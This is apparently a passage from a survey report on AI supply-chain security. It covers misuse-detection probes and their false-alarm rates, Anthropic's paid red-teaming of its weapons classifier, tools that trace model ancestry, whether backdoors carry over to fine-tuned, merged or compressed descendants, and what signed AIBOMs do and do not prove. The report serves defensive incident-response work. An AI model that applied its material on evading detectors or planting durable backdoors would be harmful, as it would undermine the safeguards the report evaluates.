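The 0.56% comes from 3,217 sessions in which real users worked with coding agents. The harmless conversations in the main test were deliberately difficult, and legitimate security work can look much like an attack. A company whose customers test networks for a living should therefore expect many more false alarms than one whose customers build websites. The Gray Swan figure is consistent with this, but it is uncertain because that set had only 431 conversations.

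Reflection AI could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. At a higher threshold, the detector flagged 0.09% of the coding sessions and 1.0% of harmless test conversations, but it caught 80% of harmful conversations instead of 94%. At that threshold, it caught 73% of harmful conversations from deployed systems.

A language model, rather than people, labeled the million passages by answering several steps of questions, and the researchers left out passages where its answers conflicted. Leaving these out probably made the test easier than real use, where a detector also has to deal with ambiguous cases. On the other hand, when the researchers checked passages that were labeled harmless but that the probe had flagged in harmful conversations, many seemed to be harmful.

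With 64 people using Beam at once, the probe reduced the amount of text the system could produce by 4.8%. The typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own graphics processor cut the loss to 0.6%, but required a fifth processor in a system that otherwise needed four.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic report a much lower figure for ordinary traffic. In December 2025 they ran a probe combined with a larger classifier on live requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting the system block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Some of the flagged requests may have been real attempts to get help with weapons, so the false-positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05% and may be lower. This is only a rough comparison with Reflection AI's probe, because few ordinary users ask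 about anything close to chemical or nuclear weapons, while many write code.

To test how much the system missed, Anthropic paid people to attack it. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, meaning a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. An older version had 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, or roughly one per 53,000. The size of the improvement is very uncertain because the testers found only one weakness in the new system. One success in 198,000 attempts also doesn't amount to a detection rate of 99.999%, since many of the attempts would probably have failed anyway.

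According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google's probes for detecting cyberattack requests did poorly on long prompts when trained on short ones, and training them on long prompts was much more expensive. The researchers changed the design so that the probes would still detect a short harmful passage in a long document. Sending only the probe's unclear cases to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could produce fewer errors than using that model for every case, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

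Attackers who know how a detector works can often lower its detection rate, so detection rates measured against attacks prepared without that knowledge are likely to be overestimates.

### What known test cases leave out

Researchers choose how many attacks to put in a test. A quarter of the files in ModelShield's first test were malicious, but perhaps one public model in 100,000 is real malware of the kind ModelShield can detect. A company therefore can't work out from such a test how many of its own alerts will be real, as the earlier base-rate calculation showed. Even live tests like Anthropic's don't settle this, because nobody has checked the millions of requests that the detector let through.

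A detector may also score well by recognising differences in style rather than attacks, if all the attacks in a test come from one source and all the harmless examples from another. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a detector can separate two sets almost perfectly without identifying malicious content. Matched pairs like those in the prompt-injection test reduce this risk.

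It is harder to test detectors against unknown kinds of attack. Researchers can leave one known kind out of training and check whether the detector still catches it. Min and colleagues did this on Llama-3-8B with ordinary classifiers trained on the same layer measurements, and the best classifier missed 5.6% of triggered requests. This is encouraging, but all seven kinds of trigger came from the same public benchmark, and a new attack could differ from all of them.

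Ali and Case looked for unknown attacks more directly by giving GPT-5.5 the system-call records of 10,000 models that ModelShield had classified as harmless. GPT-5.5 found one malicious model, which is included in the 41, and they added a pattern to catch similar ones. It also flagged a harmless model as malicious with high confidence, because the loading software had searched the same folders twice.

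## Controlled tests of ancestry detection and signed bills of materials

Ancestry tools are easier to test than attack detectors because many developers say publicly which model they started from. Researchers can run a tool on pairs of models whose relationship they already know and count its mistakes. In an incident, a false match makes an investigator spend time checking a clean model, and if the tool misses a relative, a tampered model may stay in use.

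### How often the tools are right

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 15 public models from six families. They identified each model's true parent from the publishers' documents rather than from Hugging Face tags, which the tool is meant to check. They set two models aside because they expected the tool to give no verdict on them. For each of the other 13, modelDNA ranked the true parent first among eight candidates.

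The tool also made no false match among 107 pairs from different families. The true pairs all scored at least 0.94, above the tool's threshold of 0.90. The highest-scoring unrelated pair got 0.66, which is in the tool's inconclusive range, although Bin Adil and Aamir describe this range as empty in their test.

An investigator would judge these results more harshly. One of the two models set aside was SOLAR-10.7B, the expanded model that the tool failed to match, which would be a missed descendant in an incident. The tool gave no verdict on the other, a compressed copy in a format it can't unpack, though it still ranked the true parent first. Among the 13 scored models, the tool mislabelled one lightly fine-tuned model as a compressed copy, and it identified only the family of a merged model's descendant.

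The 107 pairs also leave out wrong parents from the right family, such as Mistral 7B v0.3 for a model made from v0.1. This is fair in a test of false accusations, because the two versions are related. But if an attacker tampered only with v0.1, the investigator has to determine which version the model came from, and modelDNA declares a tie when two such candidates score within 0.03 of each other.

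The tool estimated one parent's share of each of the 32 layers in a merge of two Mistral fine-tunes. Its estimates for the attention matrices were all within 0.048 of the shares in the recipe published by the merge's author. An investigator could use such estimates to see which layers of a merged model came mainly from a tampered parent.

Cisco tested its kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, and the kit classified 96.4% of them correctly, according to figures published by Help Net Security. It found 94.6% of the related pairs (recall), and 98.1% of the matches it reported were correct (precision). These figures imply that it missed three related pairs and reported one false match.

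Cisco attributes all four errors to drastic changes. In one case, a developer had distilled a 12-layer model into a 4-layer model with half the width. In another, a developer had rebuilt a model's entire vocabulary for a specialist subject. These changes explain why the kit would miss a relative, but not why it would match two unrelated models. The kit found every ordinary fine-tuned or compressed copy, including those that another organisation had released under a new name. It also distinguished Llama 2 from OpenLLaMA, an independent model with the same architecture.

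Thakur and Khoury trained most of their test models themselves, so they knew the relationships for certain. They used 52 pairs of small networks and 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million weights each, tiny by current standards. Their method separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly in both sets. Among the language models, the lowest-scoring descendant had lost 70% of its weights to pruning and still scored 0.855, where 1 means identical. No unrelated or distilled model scored above 0.004. Ordinary cosine similarity also separated every pair, so these tests don't show that an investigator needs the newer method when nobody has disguised the descendant.

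Thakur and Khoury then compared Llama 2 7B with ten public models. Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna scored above 0.99. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 much further on code, scored only 0.336. That was still far above the seven unrelated models, which scored 0.0004 or less.

Chen and colleagues tested a new measure for distinguishing unrelated models, models of different sizes in one series, and models built from the same base. All pairs with a shared base scored at least 0.997, and no pair from the same series but with different bases scored above 0.930. Two older measures also separated these two groups perfectly. The new measure was better at telling same-series models from unrelated ones. It scored a randomly chosen same-series pair above a randomly chosen unrelated pair 85% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the better of the older measures.

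About half of the paper's more than 110 pairs are copies of the other 57 with slight random noise added to the weights. The noise hardly affected the scores for pairs with a shared base, but it cut the score for two sizes of Gemma from 0.62 to 0.03. The measure is therefore an unreliable guide to whether two models belong to the same series, though this matters little for tracing copied weights.

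Ogawa and colleagues had a harder task, because they used only the probabilities that models assign to chosen texts. They built 25 family trees from three base models and seven fine-tuning tasks. In a seven-model tree, guessing would find the right parent about 17% of the time. Their main method found it 74% of the time with the actual training examples and 56% with similar ones. A simpler method, which compares only the models' most likely next words, found it 62% and 51% of the time.

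Some results were much poorer than the averages suggest. Without the training examples, the main method found only 23% of parents in trees built from Llama 3.1 8B, while naming the base model as every model's parent would have scored 33%. Comparing the weights revealed every parent-child link in every tree, but not which model was the parent. An investigator who can get the weights should therefore use them. The trees were also unusually simple, since no model was missing and the researchers fine-tuned every model in a tree with the same settings.

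| Method | Access needed | Test | Main result | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| modelDNA | Samples of both models' weights | 13 derived models and 107 unrelated pairs | All 13 parents found, no false match | Added layers, merges within one family |
| Model Provenance Kit | Both models' weights | 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs | 96.4% correct | Heavy distillation, rebuilt vocabulary |
| Centred products of weight matrices | Both models' weights, with the same depth and width | 97 pairs of small models and 10 of public ones | Complete separation | Long further training |
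| Spectral energy | Both models' weights | 57 original pairs | Complete separation of shared-base pairs from same-series pairs | Series relatives against unrelated models |
| Trees from likelihoods | Probabilities for chosen texts | 25 small family trees | 74% of parents found, or 56% without the training examples | Unknown training examples |

The percentages in this table aren't comparable, because each group chose its own models and the groups disagree on whether a distilled model counts as a relative of its teacher.

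### What small benchmarks leave open

A tool that makes no errors in 107 pairs may still have an error rate well above zero. If the true rate of false matches is $p$ and the pairs are independent, the chance of seeing none in 107 pairs is $(1-p)^{107}$. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{107}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/107}\approx 0.028$$

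The true rate could therefore be as high as 2.8%. In fact the uncertainty is greater, because the pairs are not independent. They reuse the same 13 derived models and eight candidate parents, so one unusual model could affect many pairs.

A company checking 40 systems against one tampered model could tolerate a false-match rate of 2.8%, since it would expect about one false match. At that rate, a search of all of Hugging Face, which Bin Adil and Aamir put at about 2.9 million repositories, would produce about 81,000 false matches, too many for the search to be useful. Even a rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 290. To show with the same confidence that a tool's rate is below one in 10,000, researchers would need to test about 30,000 independent pairs of unrelated models without a false match.

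| True false-match rate | False matches in 40 comparisons | False matches in 2.9 million comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | About 1 | About 81,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 2,900 |
| 0.01% | 0.004 | 290 |

Excluding models of a different shape would shrink the search, but it would also exclude relatives like SOLAR.

The uncertainty about missed relatives is larger still. The tool found all 13 parents, but by the same calculation, its true success rate could be as low as 79%. At that rate, if a tampered model had 1,000 descendants, the tool would miss about 210 of them. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that their result shows only that the tool made no errors at this scale, and they plan a benchmark of 300 pairs.

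Cisco's kit falsely matched one of 56 unrelated pairs, an estimated false-match rate of 1.8%, but the true rate could be close to zero or nearly 10%. The kit can also scan one model against a database of about 150 base models, and at 1.8% each scan would produce two or three false matches. The 111-pair benchmark compared two named models at a time, so it doesn't show how well such a scan works.

Thakur and Khoury's method has this problem built in. It compares a reference model with several models known to be independent and uses the highest score as the threshold. With seven independent models, as in the Llama 2 test, a new unrelated model has up to a one-in-eight chance of exceeding that threshold. The very large gap between the scores suggests that the real chance is much smaller, but seven models are too few to confirm this.

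Deliberate disguise can also defeat some fingerprints, so a negative result doesn't clear a model whose maker had a reason to hide its origin.

### Whether descendants inherit the flaw

The benchmarks above can't show which descendants of a tampered model are dangerous, because their labels record each model's ancestry but not whether it inherited a backdoor or weakness.

There is some evidence that models inherit weaknesses from their parent models. Ogawa and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Tan and colleagues on adversarial prompts, which an attacker tunes to make a model misbehave. Prompts tuned on a pretrained model worked better against models fine-tuned from it than prompts tuned on unrelated models did. This is a reason to warn people who run a model's descendants when someone publishes an attack on that model.

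The result may not apply to planted backdoors. An adversarial prompt exploits behaviour that the model already has, whereas a backdoor depends on a link between a particular trigger and a particular response. Later training may weaken that link, or leave it intact because the trigger never appears in the new data. Whether the backdoor survives could depend on how the attacker planted it and what the later developer did, so an investigator shouldn't apply one survival rate to every descendant.

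Compression is usually meant to preserve a model's behaviour, which includes any backdoor, so it is safest to assume that a compressed copy of a backdoored model is also backdoored until someone has tested it. A merge is harder to judge. A weighted average that gives the tampered parent a 36% share keeps 36% of the weight changes that planted the backdoor, but the trigger's success rate need not fall by the same proportion, because a model's behaviour is not a linear function of its weights.

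Chen and colleagues measure how far training has moved a model from its base by comparing the two models' stretch directions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.976 after fine-tuning on a tenth of a public dataset and 0.889 after fine-tuning on all of it. The developer's own "Thinking" version of Qwen3-4B scored only 0.184 against its base. An investigator might use these scores to test the least altered descendants first. A low score means that the weights have changed a lot, but a particular backdoor may still be present.

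If the trigger is known, an investigator can test a descendant by running the same prompts with and without the trigger and comparing the answers. The number of prompts matters because a weakened backdoor may not fire every time. If it fires on 10% of triggered prompts, an investigator has about a 35% chance of missing it with 10 prompts and about a 4% chance with 30.

Lineage also helps when the trigger is unknown. Ogawa and colleagues cite a method by Zhong and Raghunathan for finding backdoors in fine-tuned models, which relies on the base model's weights and works less well without them. Identifying the base model therefore gives an investigator something to compare the suspect model with.

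The direction of descent also matters, because fine-tuning can pass a flaw from parent to child but not the reverse. If the investigator finds a backdoor in the shop's model and shows that the parent is clean, the parent's other children can't have inherited that backdoor from it. The investigator can then focus on the shop's own training data and any models made from the shop's version.

### What a signature on an AIBOM proves

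Ancestry tests are meant to establish a model's origins when nobody recorded them or nobody trusts the record. The alternative is to make a trustworthy record when a developer trains the model. Several projects do this with signatures.

As with a signed model file, a valid signature on an AIBOM shows whose key signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is true or complete. A supplier could use a tampered copy of Qwen-7B but list the official version as the parent, and the signature on that incorrect list would still be valid. The supplier might make this mistake honestly, not knowing where the copy came from.

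| Problem | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Someone changes the model after its hash goes into the AIBOM | The hash no longer matches |
| Someone edits the signed AIBOM | The signature fails |
| The author leaves out a dataset | The signature is valid |
| The training data was poisoned from the start | The signature and hashes are valid |
| A thief signs a false AIBOM with a stolen key | The signature is valid |

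The last three cases depend on who made the record, what they could observe, and how well they protected the key. The signing projects differ mainly in how they handle these three factors.

### Making the record during training

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training service that writes the AIBOM itself, so the developer has no opportunity to write a false account of the training. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings, but can't run any other code on the service. The service trains the model in a container, a package of software that runs isolated from the rest of the machine. It then hashes the inputs and outputs, records the software and settings, and signs the result.

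This is an improvement over tools that assemble an AIBOM after training. Vandendriessche and colleagues give the example of ALOHA, which builds AIBOMs for models on Hugging Face from the information uploaders provide. ALOHA doesn't monitor training, so it can't detect whether an uploader has substituted a different model.

The service records each training run in in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about the steps in making software. A recipient can check the signature on the AIBOM, check the underlying in-toto record, or compare the hash of a single file with the recorded one. The service can also download all the files named in the record from its own storage and check them for changes.

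Making and signing an AIBOM took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, however long the training lasted. That added only about 3% to a 13-second training run and less than 0.2% to one of nearly four minutes. The AIBOM was small compared with the model and dataset. But the tests ran on one computer with a consumer graphics card, and the service handles only a few kinds of task on tables and images. Hashing takes longer for larger files, so the results don't show how much time it would take to record the training of a large language model.

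The security results are weaker. The paper's abstract says that AIBoMGen reliably detects unauthorised changes to every artefact. It supports this with an analysis of possible attacks and defences, and gives no count of tampering attempts caught and missed. The claim is plausible for files that someone changes after training, because any change alters the hash. The analysis itself lists attacks that would succeed:

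- Poisoned data in a valid format would pass, because the service checks the structure of a dataset and not its quality or purpose.
- An attacker who broke out of the container could interfere with the training or the record.
- A thief with the signing key could produce false records. The prototype signs everything with a single key, so one theft would cast doubt on every AIBOM it had made.
- Someone who took over a legitimate account could use the service, and it doesn't yet raise an alert for suspicious activity.

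The service also allows developers to use only training procedures that its operators have approved. Vandendriessche and colleagues accept this restriction because a developer who could run any code might bypass the recording. But it would exclude many of the people whose models an investigator most needs to trace, such as hobbyists who merge models with their own scripts.

The service doesn't yet link one AIBOM to the next. If one company used it to fine-tune a model and another company then used it to fine-tune the result, there would be two signed records with no automatic link between them. An investigator could still connect them by matching a hash in the first record's outputs to one in the second's inputs, unless someone had converted or compressed the file in between.

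### When the training provider may be the attacker

AIBoMGen works only if its users trust the company that runs it. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) instead assumes that the attacker may be the company that rents out the training machines, the hub that distributes the model, or the developer who made it. For example, a dishonest compute provider could poison the data or skip a costly step, and a dishonest hub could attach a genuine signature to the wrong model.

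Atlas relies on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that shield the code inside them from the machine's operator. The processor can issue a signed report on which code is running. Atlas combines these reports with signed records of each change to a model or dataset. A separate service stores the records, and anyone checking the model compares them with the steps they expected. This comparison is meant to reveal an altered file, an unauthorised operator, or a missing or out-of-order step.

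Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype and used it in two case studies, in which they fine-tuned a BERT language model and a model that ranks search results. Protected hardware can also handle larger models with an acceptable slowdown. In separate work they cite, it slowed the fine-tuning of Llama 2 by less than 10%.

Atlas still requires trust, but in different parties: the processor, the service that stores the records and the people who check them. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that protected hardware is expensive, ties users to particular equipment and has a history of side-channel flaws. In a side-channel attack, someone learns secrets from indirect signs such as timing or power use. Atlas explicitly excludes such attacks from its scope. It also excludes attacks on a model in use, such as model theft through the interface.

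A much simpler step is to sign the finished model. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, runs a Model Signing project. Spoczynski and colleagues consider it a useful building block but not a way to track full lineage. In an incident, investigators can use a signature to check quickly whether a suspect copy differs from the file the publisher signed.

Signing systems can also write to a transparency log, a public record of signatures, as Sigstore does for software. The log helps only if someone checks it, but a publisher who does might notice a signature it didn't make, which would suggest that its key was stolen.

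### Withdrawing trust after a signed component turns out to be bad

*TAIBOM* gives each part of an AI system, including the dataset, training code, settings and weights, its own signed and versioned record, and links the records to one another. Different organisations can sign different parts, so no single company has to watch the whole process. The evidence for the design is its designers' own comparison with model cards, SPDX and CycloneDX on four tasks. The comparison included no measurements, so it shows what TAIBOM should be able to do but not how well it works.

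One of the tasks is to detect poisoned training data. TAIBOM would compare a dataset's hash with the signed one, which reveals any change made after signing. If the data was poisoned before signing, the hashes would match and the check would miss it. Once researchers had identified the poisoned dataset, an investigator could still follow the links from it to every model that used it.

*TAIBOM* suggests hashing only a sample of the blocks in a dataset that is too big to sign in full. This saves time but makes tampering easier to miss. If the system hashes a random 1% of the blocks and an attacker alters ten, the check has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. A poisoning attack that needs only a few altered examples would probably go undetected.

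The most important gap for incident response is the lack of a mechanism for withdrawing a signed statement once a problem is found. Suppose a data supplier signs a dataset, three companies train models on it, and researchers then find a backdoor in the data. The signatures on the dataset and the models are still valid, so an automatic check would continue to accept them. Someone has to withdraw the supplier's statement and make sure the withdrawal reaches everyone who relied on it. *TAIBOM* compares this to revoking the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, but leaves the mechanism to future work. It also warns that "trusted" in its name does not mean secure.

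### Matching AIBOMs to known vulnerabilities

The most detailed measurements come from Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*. They built a system for trusted research environments, which are tightly controlled computer systems where researchers analyse sensitive data such as medical records. Software agents list the installed packages before a job starts, record which libraries and models the job loads, and hash the results. The system then signs the AIBOM and checks each component against two public software vulnerability databases.

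Radanliev and colleagues ran the system on 17 data-analysis workflows containing 6,520 software components. It matched 181 different vulnerabilities to these components and raised 51 critical alerts. Its precision was 96.2% and its recall was 91.4%. If those rates apply to the 181 matches, about seven were wrong and the system missed about 16 real vulnerabilities.

Radanliev and colleagues say they benchmarked the system against two established scanners, OWASP Dependency-Track and Google's OSV-Scanner, but they report no scores for either. They also don't explain how they decided which matches were correct. These omissions make it hard to tell from the figures whether the AIBOM found more than an ordinary scan would have.

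Some errors involved libraries that appear only while a program runs and are missing from its list of packages. Others involved libraries that come with the base image, the ready-made layer of software on which developers build a container. Version names also caused errors, especially in older containers based on Debian, a version of Linux. A distributor may fix a flaw without adopting the version number that a database associates with the fix, so matching by name and version can report a flaw that has been fixed or miss one that is still present.

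Radanliev and colleagues recommend matching components by hash where possible, and marking a component as unverifiable if its identity is unclear. Hash matching is harder to adopt because vulnerability databases often identify software by name and version, so someone still has to establish which hashes belong to which entry. Marking components as unverifiable is easy and would prevent a firm from mistaking an unchecked component for a safe one.

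The system could also rebuild a past software environment from its AIBOM, which would let an investigator rerun a suspicious request on the software used at the time. Radanliev and colleagues report that the rebuilt environments matched the originals with 98.7% fidelity. In a further test, three of four sites reproduced the container exactly. The differences arose at sites that blocked the outside connections needed to look up hashes, as secure sites are likely to do.

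The time an analyst needed for each round of checks fell from 110 minutes to 41. The saving came from routine work such as checking formats and comparing package lists, so it doesn't measure the faster incident response that CISA claims for software inventories. The tests replayed workflows under controlled conditions, and the system has not yet been studied in everyday use.

All the matches concerned known flaws in ordinary software. The test included no tampered model or poisoned dataset, and public vulnerability databases would be little help in finding an unreported one. The main workflow used a conventional statistical model to predict cancer patients' outcomes, so the test also provides little evidence about agents or large language models.

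The sample AIBOM in the paper incorrectly gives the model's type as `ai-model` instead of CycloneDX's `machine-learning-model`. The validation program printed with it doesn't catch the error because it accepts any text in that field. An investigator who searched a company's records for the CycloneDX term would miss the model, even though the AIBOM had passed validation and carried a signature.

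## What public repositories and organisations actually record

A training service can write a detailed AIBOM during training, but for a model already on Hugging Face, a tool has to assemble one from whatever the uploader published there. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports how many AIBOM fields a tool could fill this way for 97,940 public models.

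### Scoring 97,940 AIBOMs

Erfan and colleagues started with a list of 2.94 million models and kept the 3.3% with more than 100 downloads. They ran each one through an open-source generator from OWASP, a software security foundation. The generator reads a model's Hugging Face repository and writes a CycloneDX record. It also gives each record a completeness score out of 100:

$$\text{score}=P\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i\,\frac{f_i}{n_i}$$

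The generator checks $n_i$ fields in category $i$ and finds $f_i$ of them filled. The weight $w_i$ is the most points that category can add to the score. $P$ is a penalty factor, which is 1 when no penalty applies. Two or three missing critical fields reduce the score by 10%, and four or more reduce it by 20%. Five or more missing fields from a second group, labelled important, reduce it by 5%, on top of any penalty for critical fields.

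| Category | Maximum points | Average share filled | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.0% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.8% | 16.4 |
| Model-card content | 30 | 19.5% | 5.9 |
| Links to outside sources | 10 | 68.0% | 6.8 |

The average points add up to 57.0. The mean final score was 54.31, about 5% lower, which suggests that most records lost 5% for missing important fields.

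The average score of 54 makes the records look more complete than they are, because even an almost undocumented model gets nearly 47 points. The generator can fill in the required fields, such as the name of the file format and a serial number, without any help from the uploader. It can also take the model's name and download address from the repository. Scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7, and 269 models shared the highest score.

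The counts for individual fields are more useful to an investigator than the total.

| Field | AIBOMs with the field filled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Name, version and package URL | 97,940 | 100% |
| Licence | 71,640 | 73.1% |
| Link to a source-code repository | 57,496 | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 38,542 | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16,393 | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13,228 | 13.5% |
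| Safety-risk assessment | 9,555 | 9.8% |
| Intended use | 0 | 0% |

If researchers found poisoned text in a public dataset, searching these AIBOMs for its name could find only models among the 38,542 that declare a dataset. Any of the other 59,398 might also have used it. The published counts don't include the parent model or a hash of the weights. In the earlier example, the firm with 40 systems used those two fields to find eight of the 11 affected.

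Models that lack one kind of documentation tend to lack others. Among models with a linked research paper, 65% also had a declared dataset, compared with 35% of the rest. Another 18,667 models had no licence, dataset or paper, and only 2.9% of these had any technical limitations listed. An investigator would probably have to start by comparing weights for these models.

### Filled fields may be uninformative or wrong

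A filled field adds the same amount to the score whether its contents are true or false, so an uploader who names the wrong dataset scores higher than one who leaves the field blank because they don't know. Nearly all the AIBOMs have a description, but Erfan and colleagues found only 211 with anything more than placeholder text. They also checked 100 AIBOMs by hand, but only to confirm that their software had copied the scores correctly from the generator's reports.

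Repositories can label a model with a licence without holding the documents that support the label. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 Hugging Face models labelled with common permissive licences, which let others reuse a model if they keep the licence text and copyright notice. Only 4.2% of the repositories contained the full licence text. Even when a model came with the text and a notice, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept the notice. This is mainly a legal problem, but a notice naming the model's owner would also give an investigator a clue to which model an application contains.

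A high score is not evidence of who made a file. Many of the top 269 are quantised copies of well-known models, such as Llama and Qwen, often in GGUF, a format for running models on one's own machine. Anyone can upload such a copy, and an attacker could copy the original's documentation along with its weights.

The choice of generator also affects the results. Seven model-card fields, including intended use and evaluation metrics, are blank in all 97,940 AIBOMs. Model cards are partly meant to state intended uses, so it is unlikely that no uploader did. The generator probably failed to recognise the text or put it somewhere else. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction method may influence which fields appear. They didn't run a second generator on the same repositories, so their results don't show how much of the low model-card score is due to uploaders and how much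 to the tool.

Records are probably worse for less popular models. Jewitt and colleagues found that 7.1% of all 1.92 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 had a dataset tag, compared with 39.4% of the sample of downloaded models. The two counts used different methods, but the gap is too large for that to be the most likely explanation.

### How many models name a parent

Fewer than 30% of Hugging Face models name a parent, according to Horwitz and colleagues' proposal for an atlas of the world's models, and later counts agree. Bin Adil and Aamir cite the proposal for the widely repeated figure that more than 60% have no documented parent, but Horwitz and colleagues give 60% as the share of models with no documentation at all.

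| Date | Models counted | Share that name a parent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Over 800,000 | Roughly 20% at most | Horwitz and colleagues, heritage recovery study |
| March 2025 | Over 1.5 million | Under 30% | Horwitz and colleagues, atlas proposal |
| August 2025 | 1,922,385 | 29.6% | Jewitt and colleagues |
| February 2026 | 2,556,240 | 29.4% | *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* |

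The 2024 figure is an estimate. Horwitz and colleagues used a language model to read the available model cards and found that only about 40% of all the models had a card with useful information about their origins, since many had no card. They then read 500 cards themselves and estimated that fewer than half of the informative cards named the immediate parent. Many named only the original base model, so an investigator would know the model's family but not which intermediate model might have introduced the fault.

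The February 2026 count searched several metadata fields for a parent and the August 2025 count searched only one, but the share of models with a usable parent link didn't rise. About 1.8 million models had no such link. Some of these must have been trained from scratch and so have no parent to name, and many others are experiments that nobody uses. In August 2025, only 7.7% of models had received any "likes" from other users. None of these counts measures the share of undeclared parents among the models that companies run, which could be much lower than 70%.

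Estimates of how many models lack a card also differ. Horwitz and colleagues put the share at more than 60% in one part of the atlas proposal and more than 50% in another. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, requested the card of each of 1.86 million models and found that 67% had one and 33% did not. The 60% figure probably comes from the 2024 study, which counted uninformative cards as well as missing ones.

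Laufer and colleagues also found that derived models tend to be documented less thoroughly than their parents. A parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derived models have cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". This makes tracing harder, because the model a company has installed is often several steps from the original, and details of the later steps are the most likely to be missing.

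A model can have few recorded upstream items because its history is simple or because the records are incomplete. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* found only 17 upstream items for the open model DR Tulu, compared with 409 for Olmo 3 Instruct, and attributes the smaller number partly to how little its sources had published.

Software can fill some of the gaps. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half lacked a licence entry, and more than half did not state how the developer had made the model from its parent. Their tool predicts the missing entries from a model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. For example, a quantised copy tends to have settings that its parent lacks. The configuration file is usually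 available even when the model card is blank, because the popular Transformers library can't load a model without it.

With the predictions added, the number of family chains in which the researchers could follow each kind of change rose from 31,795 to 131,788. They also found that fine-tuning was much more common than it had appeared from the labels. But the predictions are statistical guesses about how one model became another, and they don't identify a parent that nobody declared. An AIBOM that includes them should mark them as predictions, so that an investigator doesn't mistake them for the developer's account.

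### How developers trace the models they use

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 developers whose code on GitHub uses such models. Only 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of developers said they had traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. A Canadian public research council funded the work.

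These figures are rough. Only 7% of invited publishers and 5% of invited developers took part, and those who did may care more about documentation than most. Some respondents must have skipped the question, because 27.9% isn't a possible share of 50 people. With groups this small, chance alone could move either figure by ten percentage points or more.

The reasons people gave are probably more reliable than the exact percentages, because they match the gaps in the repositories:

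| Obstacle to tracing lineage | Publishers | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Information scattered across several sites | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| Base model not documented by its creators | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Several overlapping changes that are hard to separate | 36.0% | 24.2% |
| No standard format for lineage | 34.0% | 27.4% |

Publishers may also record information where developers don't look for it. About two-thirds of publishers put training settings in a repository's README file, while 42% of developers expected to find them in a configuration file. The two groups differed significantly over where to put 16 of 20 kinds of information. An AIBOM generator that reads only structured fields will also miss whatever publishers have written as ordinary text.

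To check which base model they were working with, 60% of publishers relied on Hugging Face tags and model cards, 56% on academic papers, and 48% on the reputation of the organisation behind the model. Only 24% of publishers and 15% of developers examined the weights or carried out a manual audit, so a tampered copy with a convincing model card would pass most of these checks.

The survey also asked what respondents would do if they learned that a parent model had a security flaw or bias. Both groups said they would rely more on testing their own models' behaviour than on identifying which models descended from the parent. Testing is necessary anyway, but someone who hasn't traced the lineage may not realise that a particular model needs testing.

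Publishers and developers showed little enthusiasm for AIBOMs. No publisher chose an AIBOM generator as a tool that would improve the supply chain, and 32% of publishers and 20% of developers expected people to resist one. More expected resistance to a requirement to use SPDX's AI profile (60% of publishers and 35% of developers). One publisher compared tracking every data source and library to counting "every grain of sand on a beach". Developers worried that generators would produce incomplete or invented entries, a reasonable concern given the blank fields in the 97,940 AIBOMs. Ajibode and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is collecting accurate information about parent models. Lack of time is part of the problem, since about 64% of the publishers who answered said that deadlines often or always prevented them from documenting a model fully.

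*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) reports similar findings from older interviews with ten specialists in AI development or SBOMs. They described the tracing of AI systems as ad hoc and inadequate. The researchers recruited this small group through professional contacts and direct emails between 2022 and mid-2023, and most of the interviews probably took place before CycloneDX had fields for models.

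Neither study surveyed a representative sample of companies on whether they keep an inventory of their models, consult SBOMs during incidents or log what their models do. Friedman's complaint that companies rarely use the SBOMs they have is an informed opinion, not a measurement. We therefore don't know how many companies could carry out even the first step of the 40-system search.

### What the law requires

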